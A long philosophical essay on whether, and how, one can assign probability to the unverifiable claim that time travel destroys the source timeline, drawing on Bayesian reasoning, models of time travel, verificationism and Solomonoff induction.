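# How to assign probability to the claim that one's own actions destroy other worlds

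## What is being asked, and why can the agent not simply check?

A hypothesis is unverifiable for a person if at least one rival hypothesis predicts that the person will see, hear and remember the same things. Most unverifiable hypotheses make no practical difference, but a few matter a great deal. Suppose an ordinary-looking act might wipe out a world full of people, and the person considering it could never find out whether it did. That person must still decide whether to act, and how reasonable each choice is depends on how probable the destruction is.

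The question of where such a probability could come from involves epistemology (the theory of knowledge and rational belief), decision theory (the theory of choice under uncertainty) and the philosophy of time travel. Hardly anyone has written about it directly, but philosophers have developed many of the tools for it while working on related problems. Time travel is the clearest case of the problem.

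### A traveller and three hypotheses

A traveller leaves the year 2040 in a time machine and arrives in 2020. She remembers a factory fire in 2021 that killed three hundred people, so she warns the owners. They replace the wiring, and the fire never happens. She is now living through a different history from the one she left. The history she left is the source timeline. Her friends and several billion other people were in it, and she wants to know what happened to it.

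If *Ending* is true, the source timeline stopped at the moment she left. M. J. Young, who runs a hobbyist site about time-travel films, holds this view. Yudkowsky (2012) reached much the same picture in *Causal Universes*. He imagined a computer that simulates the universe and handles time travel by reloading a saved earlier state, and he counted the reload as killing everyone in the later state.

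If *Continuing* is true, the source timeline goes on without her, and her friends in 2040 wait for a while and then give up. Sergiy Koshkin, who disputes Young's doctrine in Temporal Anomalies' *A Critique of the Spreadsheet Theory*, finds it more believable that history ends in the departure year only for the traveller, while the rest of the universe carries on. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay similarly asked why anyone should say the traveller "destroys" the old future when she may only have disconnected it from her own surroundings.

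If *Single History* is true, there is only one history, and time travel can influence it but never alter it. The philosopher David Lewis held this view, and his paper *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976) is still the starting point for academic work on the subject. Wasserman's retrospective of the same title (2026) explains that a traveller's departure can be a cause of events in the past, but those events were part of the past all along. So if there was a fire in 2021, the traveller's warning will go astray, or the new wiring will turn out to start it. The time-travelling necklaces in the Harry Potter novels work this way. Lewis knew of theories that give time a second dimension, but he set them aside, objecting that a traveller who revisits her childhood on such a theory will not find her playmates there, since they are on a different part of the plane of time.

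Ending, Continuing and Single History are enough to show where the difficulty lies, but there are other views. *Exterminous Hypertime* (Effingham 2021) explores a second time dimension, hypertime, in which a traveller leaves one version of history and arrives in the next. Koshkin's own theory is a hybrid in which the old history continues past the departure, while a wave of changes starting at the arrival date gradually rewrites the years in between.

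### What the evidence can do

The traveller begins with a *prior* for each hypothesis, meaning the probability she gives it before she takes the evidence under discussion into account. Let her priors be 0.2 for Ending, 0.5 for Continuing and 0.3 for Single History. Nobody has proposed these figures, and they serve only to make the arithmetic visible. She also needs *likelihoods*. The likelihood of a piece of evidence on a hypothesis is the probability that she would get that evidence if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule combines the two:

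P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. P(H) is the prior, P(E | H) is the likelihood, and P(H | E) is the probability H should have given the evidence. P(E) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Her evidence is that 2021 passed without the fire she remembers. Under Single History that cannot happen, so the evidence has likelihood 0. Her warning has the same chance of working under Ending and Continuing, so for simplicity we can set both likelihoods to 1.

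| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 2/7 (about 0.29) |
| Continuing | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 5/7 (about 0.71) |
| Single History | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ending has become more probable because the evidence ruled out a rival hypothesis. Evidence can therefore raise the probability of an unverifiable hypothesis. But the probability of Continuing has risen by the same factor, so the odds of Ending to Continuing are still 2 to 5, as they were before she looked. By Bayes' rule, the new odds between two hypotheses equal the old odds times the ratio of their likelihoods, and here that ratio is 1.

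The result does not depend on the round numbers. If her warning had only a one in ten chance of working, both likelihoods would be 0.1 and the ratio would still be 1. Single History also does not have to be ruled out completely. She may be misremembering the fire, or somebody may have tricked her into believing that she came from 2040. If she gives these possibilities a likelihood of 0.01, the three probabilities become roughly 28.4, 71.1 and 0.4 per cent, and the odds of Ending to Continuing do not change.

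In ordinary disagreements, careless priors often do little harm because enough evidence outweighs them. For example, someone might put the odds that a coin has two heads, rather than being fair, at 1 to 100. Each toss that lands heads doubles those odds, because a two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair one does so half the time. After ten heads in a row, the odds are about 10 to 1 that the coin has two heads. A friend who started out far more suspicious will by then largely agree, and after another ten heads the two will have almost nothing left to disagree about.

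The traveller, by contrast, cannot settle the question by gathering more evidence. Suppose a colleague makes the same trip with the priors reversed, 0.5 for Ending and 0.2 for Continuing. After seeing the same fireless 2021, the colleague assigns 5/7 to Ending, while the traveller assigns 2/7. They could live in the altered history for another fifty years and share everything they see there without closing the gap. Each new observation is equally likely on both hypotheses, so their disagreement comes entirely from their priors.

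The traveller cannot check by using her time machine again. If she sets it for 2040, she arrives in the 2040 that grew out of the altered 2020, where the factory never burned. Koshkin considers a string of histories, each cut short by a departure, and assumes that a traveller cannot get from one of them to an earlier one. He concludes that she could not tell such a string apart from parallel worlds that all continue. That conclusion depends on his assumption, because a traveller whose machine could reach the source timeline could set it for 2041. She would find her friends there on Continuing, but on Ending there would be no 2041 to arrive in, so the likelihoods would no longer be equal. The example stipulates that no machine can reach the source timeline and that no message can cross between the timelines.

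### Who could know

So far "unverifiable" has meant that she cannot verify the claim, but other people may be better able to. In a standard case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Travel*, a traveller steps into a machine in 2024 and observers outside see it disappear. If the same thing happens in 2040 and Continuing is true, the technicians who watch the machine vanish are still there a minute later. They know as surely as anyone knows anything that their own world has continued, but they have no way of telling her. What they may infer from this about other departures is a harder question.

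If Continuing is true, billions of people know that their world survived, whereas if Ending is true, nobody is left in 2040 to notice anything. Some people regard claims that nobody could ever check as meaningless, such as the claim that there exists an empty universe sealed off from everything else. Even if they are right, their objection does not apply to Continuing, which has plenty of observable consequences, though only for people whom the traveller will never meet again.

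### Two kinds of ignorance

"World" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. When people worry about destroying a world, they mean a place with inhabitants, such as the source timeline. When philosophers speak of a *possible world*, they mean a complete way for everything to be, including every timeline. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, follows this convention and counts an entire multiverse as a single possible world. The traveller doesn't know what reality is like, because she doesn't know which possible world is actual. In Ending, the source timeline breaks off in 2040, while in Continuing it goes on through 2041 and 2042.

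A person can also know exactly what reality is like and still not know where in it he is. *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells the philosopher John Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of Rudolf Lingens and a detailed description of the library, but however many such facts he learns, he remains lost until he can say "I am Lingens, and this is aisle five, floor six". Philosophers call ignorance about who, where or when one is *self-locating uncertainty*, and they describe it using *centred worlds*. A centred world is a possible world with a person and a time marked in it, like a map with a "you are here" arrow. Lingens may know which possible world he is in, but he does not know which person in it he is.

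The traveller's trip can give rise to both kinds of ignorance. Suppose a shepherd in 2030 lives far from any factory, and his life has so far been identical in the source timeline and the altered one. If he were told the whole truth about both timelines, he would know which possible world is actual, but he still would not know which timeline he is in. The traveller, by contrast, knows she is in the altered timeline because she remembers the fire that did not happen there, but she does not know whether the source timeline still has anyone in it.

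Some questions about one's own place differ from the shepherd's. Adlam gives the example of someone who wakes without having set an alarm and wonders what time it is. That person wakes only once that morning, so each answer belongs to a different possible world, and ordinary facts about how long people sleep are evidence about which world is actual. The shepherd has no further fact about the timelines left to discover. The distinction matters because a possible world in which Continuing holds contains many more people and moments than one in which Ending holds, and philosophers disagree over whether someone unsure of her own place should let those numbers affect the odds.

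### Why it matters

Moral discussions of time travel usually treat it as a means of rescue, and the stock example is killing Hitler. Bernstein (2024), in *Ethical Puzzles of Time Travel*, goes further and argues that easy time travel would create extensive duties to change the past. In one of her cases, a doctor can press a button, take a single antibiotic pill to a woman dying in 1880, and be home within ten minutes. In another, a driver who has just killed a child can undo the accident with a personal time machine. Bernstein thinks both are obliged to act because they would sacrifice so little.

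If Ending is true, the harm is small only for the driver and the doctor. The driver saves one child and ends a whole history, and the doctor does the same with a pill. Yudkowsky remarks that time-travel stories rarely address this, and that readers watch billions of people vanish without concern as long as the characters act as if all is well.

Bernstein considers a related danger. Even a noisy arrival can stop two people from meeting, so that a child they would have had never exists. She replies that anyone who leaves the house in the morning takes the same sort of risk, and that preventing a conception is not murder in the usual sense, since nobody suffers or grieves. The comparison with leaving the house answers the worry about conceptions well, but it helps much less with Ending, because nobody supposes that leaving the house might bring a populated world to a halt. Bernstein allows that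 the ethics of changing the past will vary with the model of time travel, and the traveller cannot find out which model is correct.

Her difficulty is greatest before she leaves, because she can get evidence that history can be altered only after the departure that may have done the damage. In 2040 she still gives Single History a probability of 0.3, and if it is true, the trip can neither save the three hundred people nor end a timeline. The rescue can succeed only if Ending or Continuing is true. Given that one of them is, her priors imply a two in seven chance that saving three hundred people also stops the source timeline, which has several billion people in it.

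## What would it mean for an action to destroy a world?

A probability for Ending can only be as clear as the hypothesis itself, which so far is just that the source timeline stops when the traveller leaves. Several published models of time travel seem to fit that description, but they differ on what happens to the people who stay in 2040, and the model with the most alarming name leaves them unharmed.

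### Saving, loading and cutting back

In *Causal Universes*, Yudkowsky describes a program that simulates a universe and saves its progress like a video game. The computer calculates each new state from the last and writes a copy to disk every nanosecond. When someone in the simulation uses a time machine to go from nine in the evening back to eight, the computer loads the eight o'clock copy, inserts the traveller and calculates forward from there. It never calculates what would have happened to everyone else after nine, which is why Yudkowsky counts the reload as killing them.

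Such a program would run the years from 2020 to 2040 once with the factory fire, then start again from 2020 without it. The traveller's friends in the first run would live through those twenty years but never reach 2041.

Small changes to the program would spare them. The program continually saves copies, so the disk may still hold the world as it was an instant before the departure. If an operator loaded that copy a thousand years later, her friends would carry on mid-sentence without noticing a gap, having only been paused. A computer with enough memory could also run the old 2040 and the new 2020 side by side. Nobody inside either history could tell which of these programs was running, although the programs differ by a few instructions, which may affect how probable each one is. Ending therefore follows only if the computer, besides reloading the past, also discards the old state for good.

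The philosopher Peter van Inwagen has a model with a similar outcome that doesn't involve a computer. Bernstein explains and extends it in *Time Travel and the Movable Present*. The model assumes the growing block theory of time, on which the past and present are real, the future is not, and reality grows with each new moment. In one example, Bianca, who lives in 2013, regrets missing the Woodstock festival and travels to 1969. Her trip annihilates the part of the block between 1969 and 2013, making reality 44 years smaller. Reality then grows again from 1969, this time with Bianca at Woodstock, and only she remembers the first version.

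Bernstein thinks the essential step is that Bianca moves the present itself for everyone, and that annihilation is optional. Moving the present leaves many of the other inhabitants of 2013 "inert or non-existent", and Bernstein lists three things that might happen to the block they were living in. Reality might stop growing when Bianca leaves, so that her mother has no years after 2013. Reality might be cut back as van Inwagen proposed, so that her mother also loses the years since 1969. Or a dark, changeless stretch of reality might go on growing past 2013. Her mother would then be frozen in a 2014 where nothing happens, which seems no better for her than having no 2014 at all.

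### Hypertime, and where the loss falls

In the philosopher Nikk Effingham's *Exterminous Hypertime*, time has a second dimension, called hypertime, and the whole of ordinary history exists at every point of it. Two principles connect these points. *Progression* holds that a traveller who leaves one point of hypertime for the past arrives at the next point. *Stability* holds that each moment at a point of hypertime exactly matches the same moment at the previous point, unless a traveller has arrived at that moment or earlier. Without Stability, a traveller aiming for 1930 might arrive in a galaxy ruled by aliens, which would be hard to call a visit to the past.

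Suppose an assassin leaves 2021 at T1 to kill Hitler. By Progression, the assassin arrives in 1930 at T2. By Stability, everything at T2 before that arrival is as it was at T1, so Germany and Hitler are where the assassin expects them. At T1 Hitler survives 1930 and war breaks out in 1939, but at T2 he dies and 1939 is peaceful.

By definition, every time exists at T1, so 2022 exists at T1 and the people there live through it. T1 therefore does not vanish at this point and give way to T2. Effingham's example of the retrorifle illustrates this. The rifle fires a bullet from 2021 at T1 to 1930 at T2, where it kills Hitler, while the shooter stays at T1. Effingham concludes that the shooter should not expect anything around him to change. The traveller's friends are in the same position, and they go on to 2041 after she disappears from 2040.

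If her trip takes anything from her friends, it does so at T2. If nobody had travelled, Stability would have made T2 an exact repeat of T1, and her friends would have lived the same lives again. Her arrival replaces that repeat from 2020 onwards. Under Stability, the altered history then repeats at each later hypertime until another traveller interferes.

Whether the loss of a repeat harms anyone is debatable. Effingham imagines a supervillain at T1 who plans to go back and destroy all life from 50,000 BC onwards. The villain offers a bystander four hundred years of excellent health in return for not interfering. The bystander would gain a very long life at one hypertime but lose an ordinary life at potentially infinitely many. Effingham does not say which is better, but holds that people should care about their selves at later hypertimes, because those selves are stages of the same person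 and present actions affect them.

The analogy with caring about next year is weaker than it looks. Next year's self will remember this year and carry on from it, whereas a self at the next hypertime starts again from birth and, if no traveller interferes, lives the same life with no memory of the earlier one. A person who values such repeats has some reason to worry about the traveller's trip. But that worry is about which lives occur at T2, and the trip doesn't cause anyone at T1 to stop existing in 2040.

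The model also rules out a familiar scene from fiction. In an episode of the sitcom *Red Dwarf*, a man changes his own past, returns to the future, and waits a few seconds for the change to reach him and erase him. Effingham works out a set of laws under which changes spread gradually, advancing through history by one instant per hypertime. Even under those laws, the man never waits to fade, because at some hypertimes he lives on undisturbed and at later ones he never needed to make the trip.

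In a note, Effingham describes a rival theory from the philosopher G. C. Goddu, *conterminous* hypertime, which is much closer to Ending. On this theory each hypertime contains only one ordinary time, and the two normally advance together. In the Hitler case, hypertime 2021 contains 2021 and hypertime 2022 contains 1930 again, which seems to leave no hypertime for the source timeline's own 2022. On the same reading, the retrorifle would presumably destroy the person firing it, since the next thing to happen anywhere would be the bullet's arrival in 1930. The two hypertime theories therefore have opposite implications for the people left behind.

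### Models on which the source timeline carries on

In branching models, the altered history is a separate universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher Michael Lockwood (1994) for a version with parallel universes, each with its own space and time. Their version relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that many universes exist side by side. A traveller who leaves one universe for the past arrives in another.

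Deutsch adds the consistency condition that, across the whole collection of universes, what comes out of the time machine in the past must match what goes in later. Suppose the factory burns in exactly those universes where nobody arrives to warn the owners, and the traveller sets out in exactly those where it burns. If a share *p* of the universes contain an arrival, then a share 1 − *p* contain a departure. Arrivals must match departures, so *p* = 1 − *p*, and *p* is one half. In half of the universes the factory burns and a traveller leaves in 2040, and in the other half a traveller arrives in 2020 and the factory survives. The trip neither creates nor destroys either group of universes.

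Branching does not make time travel harmless, because the traveller may still prevent people from being born in the universe she enters. Bernstein notes in passing that making a person exist on fewer branches differs morally from removing that person from time altogether.

Some philosophers doubt that such a journey reaches the past. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nicholas Smith argues that a traveller who enters another version of 1976 has avoided the past rather than changed it, while Goddu and van Inwagen maintain that travellers do change the past in their own hypertime models. Lewis's complaint about the missing playmates puts him on Smith's side. The dispute doesn't affect whether the people in 2040 have a 2041.

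Lewis's own model has a single unalterable timeline and avoids extra universes by distinguishing two ways of ordering events. Wasserman illustrates them with Marty, who drives his time machine from 1985 to 1955. In *personal time*, roughly what Marty's wristwatch measures, the departure comes first. In *external time*, which is time itself, the arrival comes first, and Marty gets into the machine thirty years later. For everyone he left behind, 1986 still follows 1985. In *Time Travel and the Movable Present*, Bernstein compares such a trip to leaving home for work. Bianca's mother is still in 2013, much as the house is still standing.

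According to Wasserman's review, Lewis's account is extremely popular, and the remaining worries are mostly about its details. One is that a lone, unchanging electron has nothing like a wristwatch, so its personal time needs a different definition. Another is that relativity, on its standard interpretation, has no objective order for all events, whereas external time seems to require one. The longest-running dispute is whether a traveller with a loaded rifle is able to kill his own grandfather. Lewis held that he is able to by ordinary standards, although he will fail. Wasserman thinks he is not able to, in the sense that matters when people decide what to do.

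Wasserman's review appeared in a journal issue marking fifty years since Lewis's paper. In *Introduction to the Special Issue*, the editors, Garrett and Joaquin (2026), place Lewis's critics on a range from those who accept time travel but disagree on details to those who think travel to the past is impossible. These disputes have little to do with the people left behind, since on Lewis's picture nothing happens to them. That may be one reason Ending has had so little scrutiny.

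Yudkowsky's essay raises an awkward question about Single History. If what happens at eight o'clock depends on a traveller from nine, a computer cannot calculate forward from eight. It could instead list every conceivable history and keep those that obey the laws. Yudkowsky's example is a toy world of sixteen squares, each either on or off at each of three ticks of the clock, which gives 2<sup>48</sup>, or about 281 trillion, candidate histories. He asks whether people described in one of the lawful histories would really have lived, and says he does not know.

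One reader of *Causal Universes* proposed a way for a computer to simulate time travel. The computer runs an enormous number of variants of the world, each with a slightly different traveller who has just appeared. An hour later, it deletes every variant in which the departing traveller doesn't match the one who arrived. The reader conceded that this involves "quite a lot of world-killing", but people in a surviving variant would see only a single, consistent history. An apparently unalterable past therefore doesn't guarantee that no world has ended. In this example, though, almost all of the deleted worlds would have failed the check whatever the people inside decided to do.

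| Model | Is there a 2041 for the people left behind? | What becomes of their years from 2020 to 2040? |
|---|---|---|
| Saved-state program | No, unless someone reloads the old state | They ran once |
| Van Inwagen's growing block | No | The trip annihilates them |
| Conterminous hypertime | Apparently not | They stay at earlier hypertimes |
| Exterminous hypertime | Yes, at T1 | They stay at T1, but T2 does not repeat them |
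| Parallel universes | Yes | They stay as they were |
| Lewis's single timeline | Yes | They stay as they were, and the traveller's visit was always part of them |

### Disconnected or destroyed?

Readers of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out some fiction in which characters do notice the problem. In Orson Scott Card's novel *Pastwatch*, people debate changing the past after realising that it would eliminate everyone then alive. Other readers doubted that "destroy" was the right word.

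If the old future is disconnected but goes on somewhere out of reach, Continuing is true and Ending is false, so "disconnected" is not a milder way of describing Ending.

A subtler version in the same discussion draws on *eternalism*, the view that all times are equally real. On this view, Abraham Lincoln exists in 1864 as fully as anyone exists now. A commenter extended the idea to the time of the simulating computer: the people whom the program cuts off still exist in the earlier parts of its run, just as the dead still exist in the past. An eternalist can accept all of this and still object to the trip. Lincoln's assassination harmed him even if 1864 is as real as the present, because it took away the years he would have lived after 1865. In the same way, the traveller's friends keep their years up to 2040 but stand to lose everything later. A defender of Ending can therefore accept that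 the past still exists and use "destroy" to mean that a populated world has no more future.

### Does every choice do the same?

Another reader remarked that moving through time might itself kill possible futures. Someone who marries one person gives up the children she would have had with another. If every ordinary decision replaces one future with another, the traveller's may look no worse.

Unlike the unborn children, however, the friends in 2040 exist. They have lives of their own, and the traveller may have had breakfast with them. Bernstein resists this kind of contrast in the case of the noisy arrival, where the child who is never conceived is Jane, a woman who was alive when the traveller left. Bernstein argues that, from the traveller's new position in the past, Jane is like any other child not yet conceived, and nobody has a duty to ensure that such a child will exist.

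That argument considers the traveller's position after she arrives, but she decides before she leaves, when Jane is alive. The absence of grief doesn't excuse much on Ending either, because the people who would mourn have stopped along with everyone else. Bernstein grants that pushing a button that would make a man named Jake never have existed seems worse than not pushing it, even if pushing it doesn't harm him in the technical sense. The intuition should be at least as strong for a button that stops him halfway through his life.

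A variant of the complaint is that if the traveller stays at home, the people of the altered history never live, so perhaps staying looks innocent only because of a prejudice against acting. The trip does give those people lives, but that is no evidence that it ends nothing. How to weigh their lives against the lives it ends is a question about value.

The comparison with ordinary choices holds under exterminous hypertime, because the traveller changes which lives T2 contains without interrupting any at T1. This is much more like choosing between two possible futures.

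### Have people with near copies lost anything?

A third group of readers accepted that the old world ends and asked why that should be bad if slightly different versions of everyone immediately take over. Bodies replace their atoms all the time, and people survive it. One commenter compared the trip to closing a web browser and reopening a copy saved five minutes earlier, and asked whether it would really be a different session.

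Another commenter replied that the copy does not excuse killing the original if you could have made the copy without doing so. Someone who can duplicate a universe and leave the original running, but destroys the original anyway, destroys as much value as if there had been no duplicate, provided that life in that universe was worth living. The reader who had raised the complaint answered that this does not apply to time travel. Whether it applies depends on the mechanism. Yudkowsky's computer could keep both histories if it had enough memory. If the laws of nature allow only one history at a time, making the copy requires stopping the original, and the commenter's argument no longer settles the matter.

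A simpler reply, which works either way, is that the copies are often not near. Reopening a browser after five minutes loses little, but restoring a world from a twenty-year-old copy loses everything that has happened since. If the traveller has a friend who is fifty in 2040, the friend's counterpart in the restored 2020 is thirty, remembers none of the years between, and will live through different ones.

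Anyone conceived in the source timeline after the arrival date has no counterpart in the restored state, and may never get one. Bernstein cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's claim that a person would never have existed if she had not been conceived when she was. If that is right, a time machine whose loud arrival delays a conception by one second results in a different child. For a trip twenty years back, everyone under about nineteen is at risk of having no counterpart.

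How many of them get a copy depends on the laws. *Exterminous Hypertime* contrasts two possibilities by imagining a portal to the Andromeda galaxy in 50,000 BC. A traveller stays for a few minutes, touches nothing that could affect the Earth, and comes home. Under the law Effingham calls *Local Effect*, only events that the traveller influences can turn out differently, so home is unchanged. Under *Global Effect*, the traveller's arrival allows every later chance event in the universe to turn out differently. An ancestor of Aristotle dies of a cancer that he originally escaped, Alexander the Great learns the wrong lessons and never conquers Persia, and everyone the traveller knew is gone. Under a law like Global Effect, even a careful traveller could not rely on the same children being born in the altered history.

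The complaint about copies is strongest for very short trips. After a jump of one hour, nearly everyone has a counterpart who has lost only an hour, and someone who thinks survival is the continuation of a pattern may see little harm. After a jump of twenty years, even that person has to admit that much has been lost.

### What Ending has to say

Some of these models would make the traveller's departure a catastrophe and others would not. The following statement picks out the ones that would. It comes from comparing the models, since none of the works discussed here states it in this form:

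*For each person who stays in the source timeline, nothing anywhere continues that person's life from the moment of departure, and something would have continued it if the traveller had stayed.*

"Anywhere" covers all universes, all hypertimes and all later runs of a computer, so Ending is false if the friends reach 2041 at T1 or if an operator reloads them after a thousand years. "Continues" excludes counterparts in the altered history, who start from 2020 rather than from where the friends were in 2040. A person who counts those counterparts as survivors can accept all of Ending's claims about the structure of time and still deny that it describes a massacre. Excluding them rests on a view about personal identity, which a complete theory of time travel would not settle.

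Ending does not require the years before 2040 to become any less real, and it is compatible with time having a second dimension or not. Nor does it require a paradox, as in stories where the universe perishes because a traveller kills an ancestor. In an article on the more outlandish tropes of time-travel fiction, Effingham argues that this kind of disaster is not "closely possible". An argument against it does not refute Ending, because a program can drop an old state without contradiction.

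The clause about what would have happened if she had stayed limits how much she can be blamed for. Suppose Ending is true and a colleague was going to leave 2040 an hour after her anyway. His departure would have ended the source timeline, so hers shortens it by only an hour. In the world Bernstein describes, where drivers carry personal time machines and use them after every fatal accident, no history would last long enough for a single departure to shorten it by much.

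## Can a claim that nobody can check be more or less probable?

Nothing the traveller can observe changes the odds of Ending to Continuing, so any reason to favour one must come from elsewhere. A common first reaction is that no such reason exists, because a claim without observable consequences is meaningless or at best idle.

### Meaningless, or only untestable?

The logical positivists, whose movement began in Vienna in the 1920s, turned this reaction into a doctrine called the verification criterion. As Hempel (1950) explains in *Problems and changes in the empiricist criterion of meaning*, the doctrine holds that a sentence can be true or false only if logic and the meanings of its words settle the matter, or if experience could test it, at least in principle. A. J. Ayer, who brought the doctrine to English readers in 1936, wrote that a sentence has factual meaning for a person only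 if he knows which observations would lead him to accept or reject it (quoted in EBSCO's *Language, Truth, and Logic by Alfred Jules Ayer*). By that standard, "the source timeline has ended" looks like nonsense when the traveller says it.

Ayer had trouble stating the criterion so that it excluded anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer* explains that in his first version a statement passed if, together with some further premises, it entailed an observation that those premises did not entail alone. Any sentence can pass this test with a suitable premise. For example, "the source timeline has ended" passes with the premise "if the source timeline has ended, this kettle will boil", because the two together entail that the kettle will boil and the premise alone does not.

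Ayer's second edition restricted the premises, but in 1949 the logician Alonzo Church found a way round the restriction. Let S be any sentence and let A, B and C be three unrelated observations. Now consider the compound "either A is false and B is true, or C is true and S is false". If A turns out to be true, the compound entails C, so it counts as verifiable and may serve as a premise. Add S to it, and the second half fails, which leaves B. So S entails an observation after all, whatever S was about. (If the compound already entails B without help, a similar argument shows that the denial of S is verifiable.)

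This technical failure doesn't refute the idea behind the criterion. But Ayer's own treatment of the past helps the traveller. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allowed the meaning of a statement about the past to include the evidence a person would find if she could travel to that time. The traveller can likewise say what she would find if she could reach the source timeline's 2041.

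Yudkowsky's counterexample in *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012) is the claim that on 22 March 2003 the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake. Nobody will ever be able to test this claim, but he calls it meaningful and false because it describes a way the atoms could have been arranged but were not.

An earlier essay of his, which the forum post *This Territory Does Not Exist* (2020) quotes at length, argues that anyone who dismisses the cake as untestable must also dismiss the claim that the Sun's centre contained hydrogen and helium at that moment, since no observation could tell the two apart. Yet the claim about hydrogen and helium is almost certainly true because it follows from well-tested general beliefs, while the claim about the cake has no support and is almost certainly false.

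*The Fabric of Real Things* also proposes that a statement is about our universe only if we can reach its subject by following causal links, forwards or backwards. A spaceship that has passed out of reach qualifies because we saw the shipyard that built it. The source timeline qualifies too, since it produced the traveller's memories and her machine. But we also know that objects like the spaceship go on existing when nobody is looking, because we have checked this countless times, while the traveller has much less experience of abandoned timelines.

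*This Territory Does Not Exist* quotes Yudkowsky to disagree with him. It holds that once a world causally cut off from ours has been described, it is meaningless to add that this world "really exists", and it accepts that the same goes for our own world. On this view, beliefs are maps for predicting experience, and it is a confusion to ask which of two equally predictive maps is real.

The writer admits that altruism is then hard to explain, but suspects that everything works out as normal, because we can't check the inner lives of people nearby either. That is consistent, but the traveller still has to think about 2040. If she may go on caring about neighbours whose experiences she can't check, she may also go on caring about the friends she left, and she needs a way to decide how seriously to take the possibility that they have no future.

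### Counting bits

The cake is improbable because we have good theories of the Sun. When no tested theory applies, we need a more general rule for setting priors. The usual candidate is Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to quantify it, now called *Solomonoff induction*.

It treats a hypothesis as a computer program that prints data. Imagine a computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits by tossing a coin. The chance that the first *n* tosses spell out one particular program of *n* bits is 2<sup>−n</sup>. For a program of 20 bits, that is about one in a million, and every extra bit halves it. The prior of some data *x* is then the total for all the programs that would print it:

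P(x) = Σ 2<sup>−ℓ(p)</sup>

The sum runs over every program *p* whose output begins with *x*, except programs that only add unused bits to the end of a shorter one. ℓ(*p*) is the length of *p* in bits. Short programs contribute most, but data that many programs can print also gets a higher prior.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the example of a row of zeros. A two-line Python program can print zeros forever. A program that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones needs a counter and several more lines. Suppose, for illustration, that the first program takes 20 bits and the second takes 35. After ten zeros, both fit the data perfectly, but the first has 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768, times the weight of the second. If these were the only two programs considered, the probability that the next digit is another zero would be 32,768 out of 32,769.

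*Minimum message length* is a closely related method that uses a message instead of a random program. A sender has to tell a receiver how the world works in as few bits as possible. There are 2<sup>100</sup> different messages of 100 bits, and their probabilities can't add up to more than one, so a typical one gets a prior of at most 2<sup>−100</sup>, or about one in 10<sup>30</sup>. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, says that a theory that takes 100 bits to state needs roughly 100 bits of supporting evidence. Each bit doubles the odds, as each head did for the two-headed coin, so 100 bits is as much evidence as a hundred heads in a row.

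Under Occam's razor, a theory's complexity in bits depends on the length of the description of its laws, regardless of how much matter obeys them. In Yudkowsky's terms, the razor applies to a program's code and not to the memory the program needs when it runs. Equations for the matter in one galaxy also cover a billion more galaxies. He remembers reading, though he couldn't find the source, that people used Occam's razor to argue against the idea that the Milky Way is made of millions of stars. A razor that penalized theories for the number of stars would have repeatedly misled astronomers, because the universe kept turning out to be larger than they had thought.

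The size of the second history, with its billions of people, is therefore not an argument against Continuing. Those people obey the same laws as everyone else, so including them doesn't make the program longer.

Nobody can carry out Solomonoff's calculation. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains why with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any prediction method that a computer can run, a computer can also produce a sequence in which every next digit is one to which the method gives a probability of one half or less. The method will never learn to predict that sequence. Solomonoff's method learns to predict every sequence that a computer can produce, so no computer can run it.

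In practice people estimate program lengths roughly. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that. An estimate that may be off by a factor of ten is good enough to recognise an absurdly complicated hypothesis, but too rough to detect a difference of three or four bits.

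### Implied and additional invisibles

*Belief in the Implied Invisible* applies these ideas to things we can no longer observe. Yudkowsky imagines sending a photon into one of the great voids between superclusters of galaxies. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, nothing that happens to the photon after a certain time can affect him. Even aliens who caught it after that time could never reach him to tell him. Should he believe that the photon disappears at that moment?

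He thinks the idea that the photon vanishes is silly. It would violate the conservation of energy, and the photon would somehow have to vanish at exactly the point where it stopped mattering to him. A theory in which it vanishes would have to add a law to ordinary physics.

He first explained this by saying that his priors make it simpler for the photon to go on existing. He then decided that this was not quite right, because he has no separate belief about the photon that needs a prior. He assigns a probability to a set of equations that have passed many tests, and those equations imply that the photon still exists. If laws L imply an unseen fact F, then P(F) can't be lower than P(L), so someone who is 99 per cent sure of the laws should be at least 99 per cent sure that the photon still exists.

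He calls this belief in the *implied invisible*. If he believed instead that a monster had eaten the photon, or even, for no reason, that it had hit a speck of dust, he would be believing in an *additional invisible*, an unseen event or law that nothing visible supports. Additional invisibles keep their prior probability, which is above zero but usually tiny.

The distinction can matter in practice. Suppose we could launch a ship at nearly the speed of light towards a distant supercluster, where the crew would found a colony. By the time they arrived, the expansion of the universe would prevent any message from reaching us. Anyone who thinks the colony is worth founding for its inhabitants' sake is relying on an implied invisible.

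One reader reversed the case and asked whether the passengers should worry that the Earth would vanish during their journey. This is very close to the traveller's question. The passengers can answer it easily, because the laws that govern their ship also apply to the Earth and make no exception for planets that people have left.

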